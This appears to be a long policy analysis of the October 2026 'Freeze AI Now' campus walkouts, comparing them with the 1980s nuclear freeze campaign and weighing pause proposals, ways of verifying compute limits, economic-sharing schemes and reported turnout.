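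This is sound advice on organizing, and it sets a standard that the October 20 coalition did not meet. Every major religious body in the United States except the fundamentalist denominations supported the nuclear freeze. The Catholic bishops did not formally endorse it, but in 1983 they called for the same halt in nearly the same words. The AFL-CIO, 25 national unions and the largest teachers' union, the National Education Association, also backed it. Through these churches and unions, the campaign had members in Republican districts, where a Massachusetts peace group would have had little influence. The campaign also put its headquarters in St. Louis to avoid looking like an East Coast project.

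Irreplaceable's partners in October were mostly progressive groups and included no church. A broader coalition against uncontrolled AI had formed around milder demands. The supporters of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* included the AFL-CIO's technology institute, the Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Days before the walkout, Humans First, a conservative-led group, published an "America First AI Policy" that proposed export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Immigrant groups among Irreplaceable's partners would find the visa restrictions hard to accept.

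Irreplaceable also left out the condition that Forsberg considered essential, that both superpowers freeze. She had persuaded the peace groups to demand this instead of a unilateral moratorium by the United States. The October 20 organizers used the name of her proposal, but their call to stop AI development did not depend on China and was closer to the unilateral moratorium.

### Where AI differs from nuclear weapons

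A mutual AI freeze would be harder to arrange than a nuclear one. In 1982, two governments owned nearly all the world's nuclear weapons and could halt their own weapons programs. AI models are built by private companies in several countries, and anyone can download those with public weights. Still, the companies with the strongest models are nearly all in the United States or China, so a treaty between those two countries could bind most of them.

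The American lead in AI is a bigger obstacle to a freeze. In the 1960s, the United States proposed a partial freeze on nuclear delivery vehicles, and the Soviet government refused because it feared the freeze would keep it behind. A freeze became more attractive once the two sides were roughly equal. China, whose developers are still behind, has the same reason to refuse now.

Moratto (2026), in *Why the nuclear analogy is wrong for artificial intelligence*, argued that a balance of power will not make competition over AI level off. Once each superpower could destroy the other, another thousand warheads added little, but better AI models can keep adding to a country's economic and military strength, with no obvious point at which it would have enough.

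Checking compliance would also be harder. Satellites can count missile silos, and seismometers can detect underground nuclear explosions from far away. A training run gives off no such signal, so inspectors would probably need access to the chips or the buildings. Scientists did much to make nuclear inspection acceptable in the 1980s. In 1986, American researchers were setting up seismometers near the Soviet test site. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (2026), a firsthand account by three physicists, includes a photograph of the American Thomas Cochran with the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov in Kazakhstan that year.

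The movement's example is also harder to apply to AI because its clearest victories, over the MX missile and nuclear testing, came through the federal budget. The government was the only American customer for nuclear missiles, so Congress could stop one by refusing to pay for it. AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers, so to stop them Congress would have to pass a new law and get the president to sign it. Campaigners against data centers have a closer parallel in Utah and Nevada, where the MX plan, like a data center, needed land that people were already using.

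Ordinary people also had no consumer product at stake in a freeze in 1982. Lovely himself notes that ChatGPT spread faster than any earlier consumer software. An AI freeze would deny users better versions, and some people hope AI will lead to new medicines. Daily use also helps the campaigners, because people who have lost work to AI have already experienced harm, while people in 1982 had to imagine a nuclear war.

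The comparison also depends on the kind of harm AI threatens. In *AI: What Is to Be Done?* (Wiener, 2026), a podcast for The Nation, Lovely argued that the real threat is the replacement of human labor, not the destruction of humanity. Hardly anyone gains from a nuclear war, but employers can gain a great deal from replacing their workers, so a movement based on Lovely's view would face opponents who want the outcome it fears. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford's center for international security, likewise warned against equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack, because this could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

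### The reply to Lovely

In the National Review article *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, Rothman (2026) responded to the comparison by quoting the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who called the nuclear freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". That criticism is fair against a freeze that would bind only one side, but weaker against Forsberg's proposal, which both sides would have had to accept.

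A stronger reply is that the campaign won over the public and still did not get a freeze. It had about 70 percent support, the largest rally in the country's history and the backing of most churches. Seven years passed between Forsberg's proposal and the INF Treaty. The world could survive the wait because nuclear weapons do nothing unless someone launches them, deliberately or by mistake. AI companies, by contrast, would spend those seven years selling their models and training better ones. If researchers such as Hubinger are right about the danger, a movement as slow as the nuclear freeze campaign could win the argument too late to prevent it.

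Lovely could answer that a movement can be useful without winning its main demand. The nuclear campaigners never got their freeze, but the United States built 150 fewer MX missiles than it had planned. An AI campaign that won outside inspectors or a limit on self-improving systems would have achieved something comparable. Even that partial success required the nuclear campaigners to find allies in both parties and lobby for several years after the mass protests ended.

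## What the protesters demanded, compared with earlier calls to pause

Irreplaceable's demands were less clear than those of the nuclear freeze movement in 1982. Randall Forsberg had specified that a nuclear freeze would stop testing, production and deployment. Irreplaceable's slogan, "Freeze AI Now", calls for a complete stop, but its three aims (a say, a stake and a slowdown) would let a great deal of AI development continue.

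### The wording of the demands

Irreplaceable explains each aim on its home page. A say means that "everyday Americans should decide how and where AI gets used", rather than companies that want to "surveil, scam, and replace us". A stake means "an economy that works for all of us". A slowdown means preventing AI systems that "pose existential risks to humans and the planet".

The last aim is misleadingly named. A slowdown normally means doing the same work more slowly, but Irreplaceable's sentence describes a ban on one kind of AI. The group also looks forward to AI that "expands our creativity" and "speeds up science", so a freeze fits its goals only if it is temporary.

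On the walkout page, Irreplaceable invited visitors to "sign the demand: Freeze AI Now" and promised not to give up "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives" for AI profits. Each item appeals to a different part of the coalition, from graduates looking for work to people afraid of extinction.

The protesters' demands differed by city. In Boston, demonstrators wanted a "national" freeze and more public participation in decisions about AI, according to Boston 25 News. In San Francisco, KQED reported, they wanted a pause so that the public and Congress could set guardrails on the development and use of AI. News 12 reported that students in New York called for "new restrictions and guardrails", a demand that almost any AI law would meet, even one without a freeze.

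These versions suggest that Congress would impose the freeze and that it would apply within the United States. They don't specify which work would stop. "AI development" could mean only the largest training runs, or it could include a hospital adapting an existing model to read X-rays. The slogan and the three aims also don't specify which agency would inspect the companies or what would happen to a company that continued the work.

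The sign-up form for the MIT workshop, *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy*, sets an unusual condition for lifting the freeze by calling for a plan that covers "shared benefits" as well as safety and public oversight. Even if a company proved that its next model was perfectly safe, it would still have to wait for a plan to share the gains. The requirement to share benefits suits people who marched over jobs, but it makes it easier for opponents to say that the campaign is using safety as a pretext for redistribution.

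### How the earlier calls answered the same questions

Each of the earlier calls was more specific on at least one of these points. The most recent street campaign was Stop the AI Race, which later became a walkout partner. *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (Dada, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the group led nearly 200 people past the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. It wanted the leading companies to pause together. Organizers also asked companies to commit publicly to pausing if the risks became too great, Dada added, which could require one company to pause while its rivals continued.

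| Call | What stops | Who must stop | What ends it | Who enforces it | Economic demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI laboratories | At least six months pass | The laboratories, or governments if they refuse | No profit sharing, but institutions to cope with economic disruption |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Everyone | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support | Open | None |
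| Stop the AI Race, March 2026 | Development of frontier models | Each leading company, if the others stop too | No end point reported | The companies, through public promises | None reported |
| Sanders and Casar bill, September 2026 | Superintelligence and its "precursors" permanently; systems trained with at least 10^25 operations temporarily | Anyone under US law | For the pause, a fully staffed Department of AI with clear rules | The department and the courts | None in this bill |
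| October 20 freeze | "AI development" | Developers in the United States | A plan for safety, public oversight and shared benefits | Congress, by implication | Yes, as a condition for restarting |

Even the entries that seem precise can be read in more than one way. The 2025 statement refers to the "development" of superintelligence, but Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) described a ban on research that could lead to it. That ban would cover far more work, since much ordinary AI research could eventually lead to superintelligence.

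The October demand is the only one of the five that makes economic sharing a condition. A ban on superintelligence would still have large economic effects. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* quotes a campaigner who argued that superintelligence "by definition, can replace every human job". If so, preventing it would protect more jobs than any retraining program, though it would not help people who lose work to weaker systems.

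An older bill from Sanders resembles the October demand more closely than the superintelligence ban does. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which he introduced on March 25, would halt new data center construction until Congress enacts a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. According to *No More Blank Checks for AI*, a Resistbot petition that activists started six days after the walkouts, those protections would prevent new data centers from raising people's utility bills or harming the environment, give nearby communities a say, and deny the projects public subsidies.

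Like the freeze, this bill would stop the work first and settle the rules later, and the rules would cover household costs as well as safety. The condition for lifting its moratorium is firmer, because Congress would have to pass a law, not just "a plan". But, like any data center moratorium, it would act slowly.

### Ways to give people a say

Legislation is the most obvious way to give people a say. Irreplaceable wants a federal law in 2029, but a federal law can override state laws, which is called preemption. Public Citizen, one of the walkout partners, was already fighting preemption alongside other groups. They had gathered more than 25,000 petitions against it, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Petition Urges Democratic AI Commission to Oppose Preemption*. Over 3,000 came from the districts of the three House Democrats who lead their party's commission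 on AI.

Congress could avoid the conflict by setting minimum standards that states may exceed. But AI companies will probably demand a single national standard in return for accepting strict limits. The coalition might then have to choose between the federal law it wants and the state laws that some of its members are defending.

Local governments can influence what companies build. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a huge proposed data center after residents objected to its use of water and power. The developer went ahead outside the city limits but switched to a cooling system that needed much less water.

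Workers can bargain over AI through their unions. According to *Save Seattle journalism*, an Action Network petition supporting the Seattle Times union, the newspaper has strong ethical guidelines on AI, but management balked at writing them into a contract or promising not to replace union journalists with AI. A union can enforce a contract, whereas an employer can change its own guidelines whenever it likes. Members of the New York Times Guild rallied for stronger AI protections in May 2026.

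Most people can't take this route, since only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union. *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle* (Smith, 2026) called for new ways of organizing that go beyond labor law and the shop floor.

Citizens' assemblies are the least familiar option in the United States. Pull the Plug, which helped organize the London march in February, wants assemblies whose decisions have legal force. An assembly usually has about 100 members, chosen by lot to resemble the population in age, sex and region. They hear from experts and campaigners over several weekends and vote on recommendations. In 2017, an Irish assembly recommended loosening the country's abortion ban, and voters agreed in a referendum the next year.

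The method suits AI because members have time to learn about a technical subject and don't depend on campaign donors. But the United States has no national referendum, so Congress would have to turn an assembly's recommendations into law. Whoever chose the expert witnesses would also have a lot of influence over the result.

Most of these methods give people more control over how employers and neighbors use AI than over which models companies build. A town can refuse a building, and a union can protect its members' jobs, but people would need legislation to stop OpenAI from training a more dangerous model in another state.

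### What a stake might pay

The stake is the vaguest of the three aims. Irreplaceable describes it in its careers form as federal policy that "ensures everyone benefits economically from AI". Either cheaper electricity or a monthly check could meet that description.

How much help people will need depends on how many jobs AI takes, and economists disagreed about that in 2026. When The Wall Street Journal surveyed 16 leading economists in June, eight expected no net change in the number of jobs, five expected a loss and three expected growth. In July, more than 200 economists, AI researchers and Nobel laureates signed a short warning about AI and jobs, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

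A public wealth fund is attractive under this uncertainty because it would own stock in AI companies and pay the public from the returns, so the payments would be largest if the companies grew rich by replacing workers. Sanders's June bill, mentioned in ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026), would create one. OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund in April, and Altman had already suggested in 2021 that large companies hand over 2.5% of their value in shares every year.

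The government could also tax AI companies' income and send people the money directly. In 2025, Amodei suggested that companies pay perhaps 3% of their AI revenue to the government. A tax on profits would be more conventional, but it would raise little while the companies are spending heavily to expand.

These examples show roughly what each method might pay. The tax bases and most of the rates are invented for illustration, and each example divides the money equally among 340 million Americans.

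| Method | Assumed tax base | Money to pay out | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time 10% tax on stock, put in a fund that pays out 4% a year | Companies worth $5 trillion | $20 billion a year from a $500 billion fund | About $59 a year |
| 3% tax on revenue | $500 billion a year | $15 billion a year | About $44 a year |
| Extra 10% tax on profits | $100 billion a year | $10 billion a year | About $29 a year |

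None of these would replace a lost salary. If the companies' value rose tenfold, the fund's payment would rise to about $590. To pay everyone $1,000 a year, the fund would need $8.5 trillion. A 10% tax would raise that much only if AI companies were worth $85 trillion, which is probably more than all listed American companies were worth in 2026.

Alaska pays its residents such sums from a fund built on oil money, with a dividend of $1,000 in 2025. But Alaska's fund had more than $80 billion for about 740,000 people, or over $100,000 each, while the AI fund in the example would have less than $1,500 per person. A stake large enough to live on would require a much higher tax, a far larger AI industry, or limiting payments to people who lost their jobs.

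A wealth fund could also weaken support for the freeze. If AI stocks paid everyone a dividend, a law that stopped new models would cut that dividend, giving voters a reason to oppose it. Alaskans have been in a similar position with oil. A tax on revenue creates the same conflict less directly, because people wouldn't see their own fund lose value. Irreplaceable could avoid the problem by winning the slowdown first, but the workers in its coalition might not want to wait.

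### How inspectors could tell that companies had stopped

People inside the industry had begun preparing for a slowdown before the protests. In July 2026, staff from competing AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that the signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior researchers at Meta and Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised the statement for distinguishing between laying the groundwork to slow AI and calling for an immediate slowdown. The October protesters wanted an immediate stop, but they would need the same groundwork, because a company that suspects its rivals of breaking a freeze has a strong reason to break it too.

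The usual starting point is a reporting threshold, which requires companies to tell the government about any training run that uses more than a set number of arithmetic operations. A company can calculate a run's total beforehand by multiplying the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. Nvidia's H100, which many companies bought from 2023 onward, performs up to about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that during real training. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 operations, the limit in the Sanders and Casar bill, in about 29 days, and 100,000 chips would reach it in about three days.

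Some companies already have to make this calculation. The European Union requires developers to notify its regulators when the training of a model passes 10^25 operations, and a 2025 California law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26.

A Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, also uses 10^26 to define the systems it covers, according to CongressDocket, and would let Congress approve a different definition later. The bill would make the Department of Energy test those systems, with fines of at least $1 million a day for companies that refuse to comply, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). The minimum fine would be too small to enforce a freeze. A company that broke the rules for a 90-day training run would owe $90 million at that rate, which it could treat as another expense for a model that already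 costs hundreds of millions.

Reports can be false, so inspectors would need to check them against something physical. Chips are a good choice because few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia and a handful of others design them, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most. A government could record each chip's serial number at the factory, register every sale, and send inspectors to confirm that the chips are where the owner says they are.

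Chips could also help prove their location. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within two thousandths of a second must come from a chip less than 300 kilometers away. Using several servers in different places would narrow down its position. Smuggled chips, older chips without this feature, and chips from China's own factories would still be missing from the register.

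Large data centers are hard to hide. A center with 100,000 H100s would draw about 140 megawatts, more than the average use of 100,000 American homes. Satellites can spot the cooling equipment, and electricity companies know who buys that much power. But the 10,000 chips that could reach the Sanders and Casar limit in a month need only about 14 megawatts, as much as many ordinary data centers use. Inspectors looking for the biggest buildings could miss an illegal training run in a medium-sized one.

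Once inspectors find the chips, they have to work out what the chips are doing. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions, and most proposals for a freeze would still allow answering questions. Training usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while a small group can serve customers by itself, so inspectors could limit the connections between groups. They could also ask a company to save copies of a model during training and then repeat a short stretch to check that the declared work produces the same result. Both methods would require companies to let inspectors inside.

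Reinforcement learning makes the distinction less clear, because a model in training spends much of its time generating answers, as it does for customers. Limits on connections would therefore restrict post-training less than pretraining.

How widely inspectors would have to look depends on what the freeze covers. For a freeze on the largest pretraining runs, they could begin with a few dozen sites. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, published a draft treaty that would monitor even clusters equivalent to more than 16 H100s. That would catch far more development, but inspectors would have to visit universities and ordinary businesses as well as the leading companies. A freeze on all "AI development" would be very hard to verify, since a researcher can test a new idea with a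 small number of chips.

### Would China catch up?

A "national" freeze, like the Sanders and Casar bill that Marcus opposed, would bind only the United States. Chinese developers could use a long freeze to catch up and then pull ahead, which would leave the world's most powerful AI under a government that American voters cannot influence.

Chinese developers might find it harder to pull ahead of American ones than to catch up. Some train their models partly on the outputs of American models, so a freeze would leave them with less to copy. Chinese developers also have fewer advanced chips, and Sanders's data center bill would add to this disadvantage by banning exports of them to countries without their own AI safety laws. But these obstacles would only delay Chinese developers.

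Supporters of a freeze can answer that several leaders of AI companies, including Hassabis, have said they would slow down if others did. In February, Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. These statements show some support for a joint freeze, but they don't help a campaign that asks one country to go first.

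The answer also depends on what each country expects from superintelligence. If it would give its owner control of the world, each country has a reason to race whatever the other does. A country would gain nothing by racing if nobody could control superintelligence, because the winner would be destroyed along with everyone else. Governments that are unsure which is true may still agree to stop if each can check that the other has stopped.

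A short American freeze could be worth the risk as an opening offer to China. Congress could write the law so that the freeze ended if China had not joined within, say, three months, and American companies would then lose only part of their lead. The October demand had no such deadline. Adding one would give its campaigners a better answer to the objection that China could catch up during a freeze.

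### A sudden jump after the freeze

People can still find better training methods and build faster chips while training runs are stopped. Suppose that each year the computing needed for a given result falls to a third and the largest data center doubles in size. After a three-year pause, a company could begin a training run effectively 216 times as large as before (27 times from better methods multiplied by 8 times from more hardware). Its next model might be far more capable than anything people had learned to control.

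However, that company would have had at least as much computing power and knowledge after three years without a freeze, and would have trained several models along the way. So a freeze would not make the AI of 2030 more capable than it would otherwise be, but it would remove the intermediate models that researchers could learn from. This is a real loss if Amodei is right that the models of 2026 misbehave in informative ways.

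Lawmakers could reduce the jump by stopping data center construction along with training, and by raising the permitted size of a training run in small steps after the freeze ended, with tests at each step. A freeze would also slow progress indirectly, because investors would buy fewer chips for models that nobody could legally train, and because researchers need a lot of computing to test new methods. The danger of a sudden jump is therefore a better argument for lifting a freeze gradually than for not having one.

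### The cost of waiting

Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, opposed the Sanders and Casar bill on the day its sponsors announced it. In a statement from ITIF (2026), he said more capable AI systems could speed up medical breakthroughs, improve productivity and lower costs for American families, and argued that a freeze would delay these benefits.

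A freeze would leave existing models in place, so people would lose only the extra benefit that newer models would have brought. That loss could still be large. About 62 million people die each year worldwide. If new AI would have prevented a tenth of those deaths from the first day, which is a very generous assumption, a three-year freeze would lead to about 19 million deaths that could have been prevented.

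The possible benefit is even larger for anyone who takes the risk of extinction seriously. With about 8.2 billion people in the world, reducing that risk by one percentage point would save 82 million lives on average. On these assumptions, a freeze does more good than harm if it lowers the risk by more than about a quarter of a percentage point. If the risk is more than 10%, as Hubinger estimates, a freeze would need to remove only a small part of it.

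A freeze would reduce the risk only if researchers used the time to learn how to control more powerful systems, or governments used it to build institutions that could stop the dangerous ones. Otherwise, people would bear the drawbacks of the delay and then face the same danger. This is the best reason to require measured progress on safety, rather than just a plan, before lifting the freeze.

People who marched because of jobs would count delay as part of the benefit, because it gives workers time to retrain and politicians time to decide who should share the gains. Castro's argument about lower prices is also less persuasive to someone who no longer earns a wage.

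### Is the demand too vague to enact?

Congress could not enact "Freeze AI Now" as it stands. A law would have to specify which activities were illegal, so that judges could punish violations, and when companies could resume them.

Lovely offers a partial defense in his article on the nuclear freeze, quoting Forsberg's observation that most of the public avoided campaigns against single weapons because they involved "technical and quantitative arguments". The Sanders and Casar bill has the same drawback, and its list of banned abilities still covers systems already in use, as Reason showed. A march organized around that list would probably attract fewer people and start more arguments.

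Forsberg's nuclear freeze proposal was simple and specific. A voter could understand it in one sentence, and a negotiator could tell from the same sentence that building another missile would break it. The AI campaign could similarly demand that the United States and China stop training models larger than today's until inspectors can verify that new ones are safe. That demand would still need a numerical size limit, and it would leave out data centers, jobs and profit sharing, which are the reasons many people marched.

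The omission would be a serious problem for Irreplaceable, whose coalition depends on those causes. It could keep them in its broader agenda and define the freeze separately and more narrowly. Forsberg took four pages to explain her freeze, but the marchers in Central Park could call for it without putting the full explanation on their signs.

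## The walkouts on campuses and in cities, October 20, 2026

Neither Irreplaceable nor any news organization appears to have published a national turnout figure for October 20. Journalists reported protests in four places: SUNY Purchase and Fordham University in New York, Florida A&M University in Tallahassee, and outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. Organizers very likely held events elsewhere, since the number of places usually given is about 50, but there is no independent account of most of them.

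### Where the number 50 comes from

KQED reported rallies across "50 U.S. cities and college campuses", while other accounts reported more than 50 cities. The second claim is larger because one city can have several campuses. As of October 16, the 22 sites on Irreplaceable's map were in 19 cities and towns. Nine were in Maryland and Massachusetts, and the other 13 were in ten other states and Washington, D.C.

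The figure of 50 most likely came from Irreplaceable, since a reporter covering the San Francisco rally could hardly have checked the other 49 places. An organizer would probably know how many people had offered to host a walkout, but might not know that day how many had held one.

To reach 50, Irreplaceable would have needed 28 more sites in four days. That is believable, because the map was incomplete. It had no sites in California, New York or Florida, so it was missing all four protests that journalists reported. By October 18, organizers in Boston were expecting students from Harvard and Tufts, and neither university had been on the map.

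### Why a listing is not an event

The 22 listings, including those for Fayetteville, Arkansas, and Providence, Rhode Island, all linked to the same sign-up page on Mobilize, a website many progressive groups use to advertise events. None gave a time or meeting place. Local hosts normally create their own page with an address and start time, so Irreplaceable may still have lacked hosts for some of these places four days before the walkout.

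Before it listed any sites, Irreplaceable promised to tell people who signed up which one was nearest. By collecting names first, it could see where there was interest, look for someone to lead a walkout there, and stay in touch with people if their local walkout fell through. But this means that a listing could represent thirty committed students, one volunteer, or a campus where Irreplaceable still hoped to find a volunteer.

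Local news offers a rough check on the listed campuses. The University of Maryland, College Park, was on the map. Wolfe's *UMD students storm president’s speech to protest racist image* (2026) reports that five days before the walkout, more than 100 students there disrupted a speech by the university's president. The club tennis team had shared a racist image, and the students objected to how the university had handled it. Brown University was also on the map. The radio station 94HJY covered a march there earlier in October in *Brown University Students Protest Sexual Violence On College Campuses* (2026).

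So reporters were paying attention to student protest at both universities that month, but there is no known news report of an AI walkout at either one, or at the University of Michigan, another listed site. This is some evidence that any walkouts there were small. Small walkouts could have gone unreported, because twenty students leaving class quietly are much less newsworthy than a hundred interrupting a president.

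### The confirmed protests

News 12, a local television station, reported that dozens of SUNY Purchase students from different majors took part. SUNY Purchase is a public college north of New York City with roughly 3,000 students, so even a crowd of 60 would have been about 2 percent of them. The station also interviewed a student at Fordham but gave no crowd figure for that campus. Its headline referred to students "across New York," based on these two campuses.

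The third campus was Florida A&M, a historically Black public university. White (2026), in *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout calling for a pause*, reported that students there joined the protest because they were concerned about surveillance, privacy and their job prospects.

| Place | Reported by | Crowd |
|---|---|---|
| SUNY Purchase, New York | News 12 | Dozens |
| Fordham University, New York | News 12 | No separate figure |
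| Florida A&M University, Tallahassee | White | Not known |
| OpenAI's headquarters, San Francisco | KQED | About two dozen |

A protest probably took place in Los Angeles, but its size and location are unknown. KQED, reporting from several hundred miles away, named the city as one where activists rallied but gave no details.

### What organizers planned in Boston

Boston had the most ambitious announced plan. Organizers told Boston 25 News that they expected students from MIT, Harvard, Northeastern, Boston University, Wellesley, Tufts and UMass to walk out of class. The students would join professors, workers and other residents outside the Massachusetts State House from 1 p.m. to 3 p.m. A local group, the Massachusetts AI Action Network, was sponsoring the rally, and Irreplaceable sponsored the national day.

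Boston 25 News published this on October 18, two days before the event. On the day itself, the Springfield radio station WHYN ran *Boston-Area College Students To Participate In Nationwide Demonstration On A-I Development* (2026), which named the same seven universities and also described the walkout as a plan. Several other iHeart stations carried the same text, so their versions are not additional confirmation.

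The photos could also mislead a hurried reader, because some showed other events. Boston 25 News used a photo of a small group holding signs outside New York's City Hall on October 5, before a city council hearing on AI safety. WHYN used one of actors on a picket line in New York.

There is no known news report of the rally. It probably took place, since it had a named sponsor, a fixed time and a public location, which the sites on the national map still lacked on October 16. It is not known how many people came or whether all seven universities were represented. The State House is a few minutes from MIT by subway, but a student at Wellesley, about 15 miles away, would have needed most of the afternoon to attend.

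Boston also shows why a count of places is hard to interpret. Irreplaceable's map listed five Massachusetts campuses separately, although their students planned to meet at one rally. Depending on the method, that crowd could count as one place or as seven. If the national total of 50 includes many such clusters, there were well under 50 separate crowds.

### Why students walked out

Ryan Dolinsky, the SUNY Purchase senior, would soon be looking for an entry-level coding job and feared that AI would take those jobs. He told News 12 that other entry-level jobs were also at risk. Students at Florida A&M worried about their future jobs too.

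Another SUNY Purchase senior, Zoe Marks, worried about AI's effect on people's minds. "People aren't able to read or write anymore", Marks told the station, adding that people need AI to write basic essays. That is an exaggeration, but a survey by the Lumina Foundation and Gallup, cited by ThePrint (2026), found that 57 percent of American college students used AI for coursework at least weekly.

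Freezing development would do almost nothing about this complaint, because existing chatbots already write passable essays. Schools and colleges can address it without waiting for Congress. In September, New York City's public schools banned student use of generative AI through eighth grade, and a college can have students write essays by hand in class.

Quincy Aust, a freshman at Fordham, called AI a dangerous and unregulated tool. This reason fits the demand best, since the freeze was supposed to last until rules were in place. "Unregulated" is slightly too strong, because states such as California already had some AI laws, but the United States had no comprehensive federal law.

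The concern about surveillance at Florida A&M probably comes partly from the Dream Defenders, a Florida group whose name the station attached to its story. Young activists founded the group in 2012 after the killing of Trayvon Martin, and it has campaigned against aggressive policing ever since. Police in several American cities have wrongly arrested Black people after facial recognition software misidentified them. Such software is cheap and already in use, so limits on how the police use AI would help students who object to it more than a halt to new models would.

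None of the students whose reasons appeared in these reports mentioned extinction, although Irreplaceable's walkout page warned near the top that AI could kill everyone. The sample is tiny, and local reporters may prefer quotations about jobs to ones about extinction, but it suggests that students came mostly for what Irreplaceable calls a say and a stake. In Boston, too, the organizers expected speeches on jobs, the economy, democracy and the environment, with the danger from AI itself appearing only as "public safety".

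### How organizers recruited on campus

A walkout announced on a national web page still needs someone on each campus to choose a time, book a room for planning and persuade friends to come. The best record of that work is from MIT, where a workshop called *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* recruited organizers a week before the walkout. It ran from 6 p.m. to 7:30 p.m. on October 13, as the part of a series that dealt with labor, democracy and inequality.

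The sign-up form asked how people had heard about the workshop. The choices included posters, word of mouth, a newsletter for graduate students, "dormspam" (MIT's name for emails that go to every dormitory at once) and an email from Radius, an MIT program on ethics. The Radius option suggests that the organizers were using an existing group's mailing list. The form was open to professors and staff as well as students. It also asked whether people wanted to join "our action network" permanently, perhaps as leaders.

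A week is little time to organize a walkout from scratch, so campuses with an active group had a big advantage. Florida A&M is a likely example. The Dream Defenders were not among Irreplaceable's 22 national partners, but they already knew how to organize students in Florida. The Sunrise Movement, which was a partner, had already run a national student walkout after Donald Trump's election victory, according to Common Dreams' *'Ready to Fight' for Climate, Students Walk Out Over Trump* (2024).

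The date probably made recruiting harder. October 20 was two weeks before the midterm elections, and partners such as Voters of Tomorrow and Blue Future would have wanted their volunteers registering voters and knocking on doors. It also fell in the middle of the semester, when many students have exams.

Many students disliked AI. In May, graduates and their families at the University of Central Florida booed a speaker who compared the rise of AI to the industrial revolution, and some shouted "AI sucks", ThePrint reported. That audience was already seated and could boo without planning, but to get students out of class on a Tuesday, organizers had to reach each of them beforehand.

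### How universities reacted

No university is known to have punished students for walking out on October 20 or to have taken a public position on the freeze. MIT let the organizers hold their workshop in a room on its main campus, but that does not show that it agreed with them.

Universities had little reason to intervene. The protesters wanted Congress to stop the AI companies, so a university president could not have granted their demand. Small, peaceful crowds also cause little disruption, and professors can respond to a walkout by marking the missing students absent.

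Even so, students in Florida had a recent reason to be careful. Florida International University disciplined seven students who had taken part in a silent protest against immigration enforcement in March. Bustos and Rivero (2026) reported in August, in *A Florida university is being sued for disciplining students*, that the students had sued, alleging that the university violated their right to free speech. Florida International is a state university, like Florida A&M, so the First Amendment applies to both. State universities can enforce neutral rules on attendance, noise and blocked doorways, but they may not punish students for their opinions. Private universities such as Fordham and MIT are bound mainly by their own policies.

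The Florida International case shows that a student can face consequences even for a quiet protest, which matters when organizers are asking people to join a cause they have only just heard about. The case was unrelated to AI, and there is no evidence that it kept anyone away on October 20.

### Compared with other student protests

The published crowd figures add up to only about 50 people, counting "dozens" at SUNY Purchase as two dozen, and the true total was certainly higher. If all 50 places held an event and each drew 25 to 50 people, 1,250 to 2,500 people took part. Boston, which was drawing on seven universities, could have raised that total considerably. But news crews tend to go where organizers promise a crowd, so the events they missed may have been smaller than the ones they covered, and some of the 50 places may have drawn nobody. The total could therefore also have been as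 low as a few hundred.

Protests for other causes have drawn far more students from fewer places. In September 2025, more than 1,000 students walked out at four universities in Washington, D.C., to protest President Trump's deployment of federal forces in the city, according to Free DC's *More than 1,000 DC College Students Walk Out to Protest Federal Occupation*. Free DC campaigns against federal control of the city, so it had a reason to round up, but even half its figure would average 125 students per campus. One of the four, George Washington University, was also on Irreplaceable's map.

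Four weeks after the AI walkouts, thousands of students in the Los Angeles area left class over immigration enforcement, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Thousands of Los Angeles-area students walk out to protest immigration Gestapo* (2026). The outlet openly supports such protests, so its number deserves some caution. If the number is roughly right, more students walked out in one metropolitan area in November than probably did in the whole country on October 20.

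The best-known national student walkout of recent years, in March 2018, was much larger still. Organizers estimated that about a million students left class to demand gun control, a month after a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. The youth branch of the Women's March, one of Irreplaceable's partners in 2026, led the walkout and asked students to leave for only 17 minutes, one for each victim.

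Students in all these protests were reacting to something that had already happened to people like them. Soldiers were on the streets of Washington, and many students in Los Angeles have relatives who could be deported. By contrast, a graduate who can't find a programming job may suspect AI but can rarely prove it, and the most serious danger Irreplaceable warns about has not happened. The 2018 organizers also had a month in which the shooting dominated the news, while some of Irreplaceable's sites had no meeting place four days before the event.

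A general lack of interest in protest doesn't explain Irreplaceable's small crowds. In October 2025, members of the American Association of University Professors joined millions of people at the "No Kings" rallies against Trump, according to the AAUP's *November 7 Protests Send Powerful Message*. Students and professors were willing to march, but the AI protests had to compete with causes that had more experienced organizers and more immediate victims.

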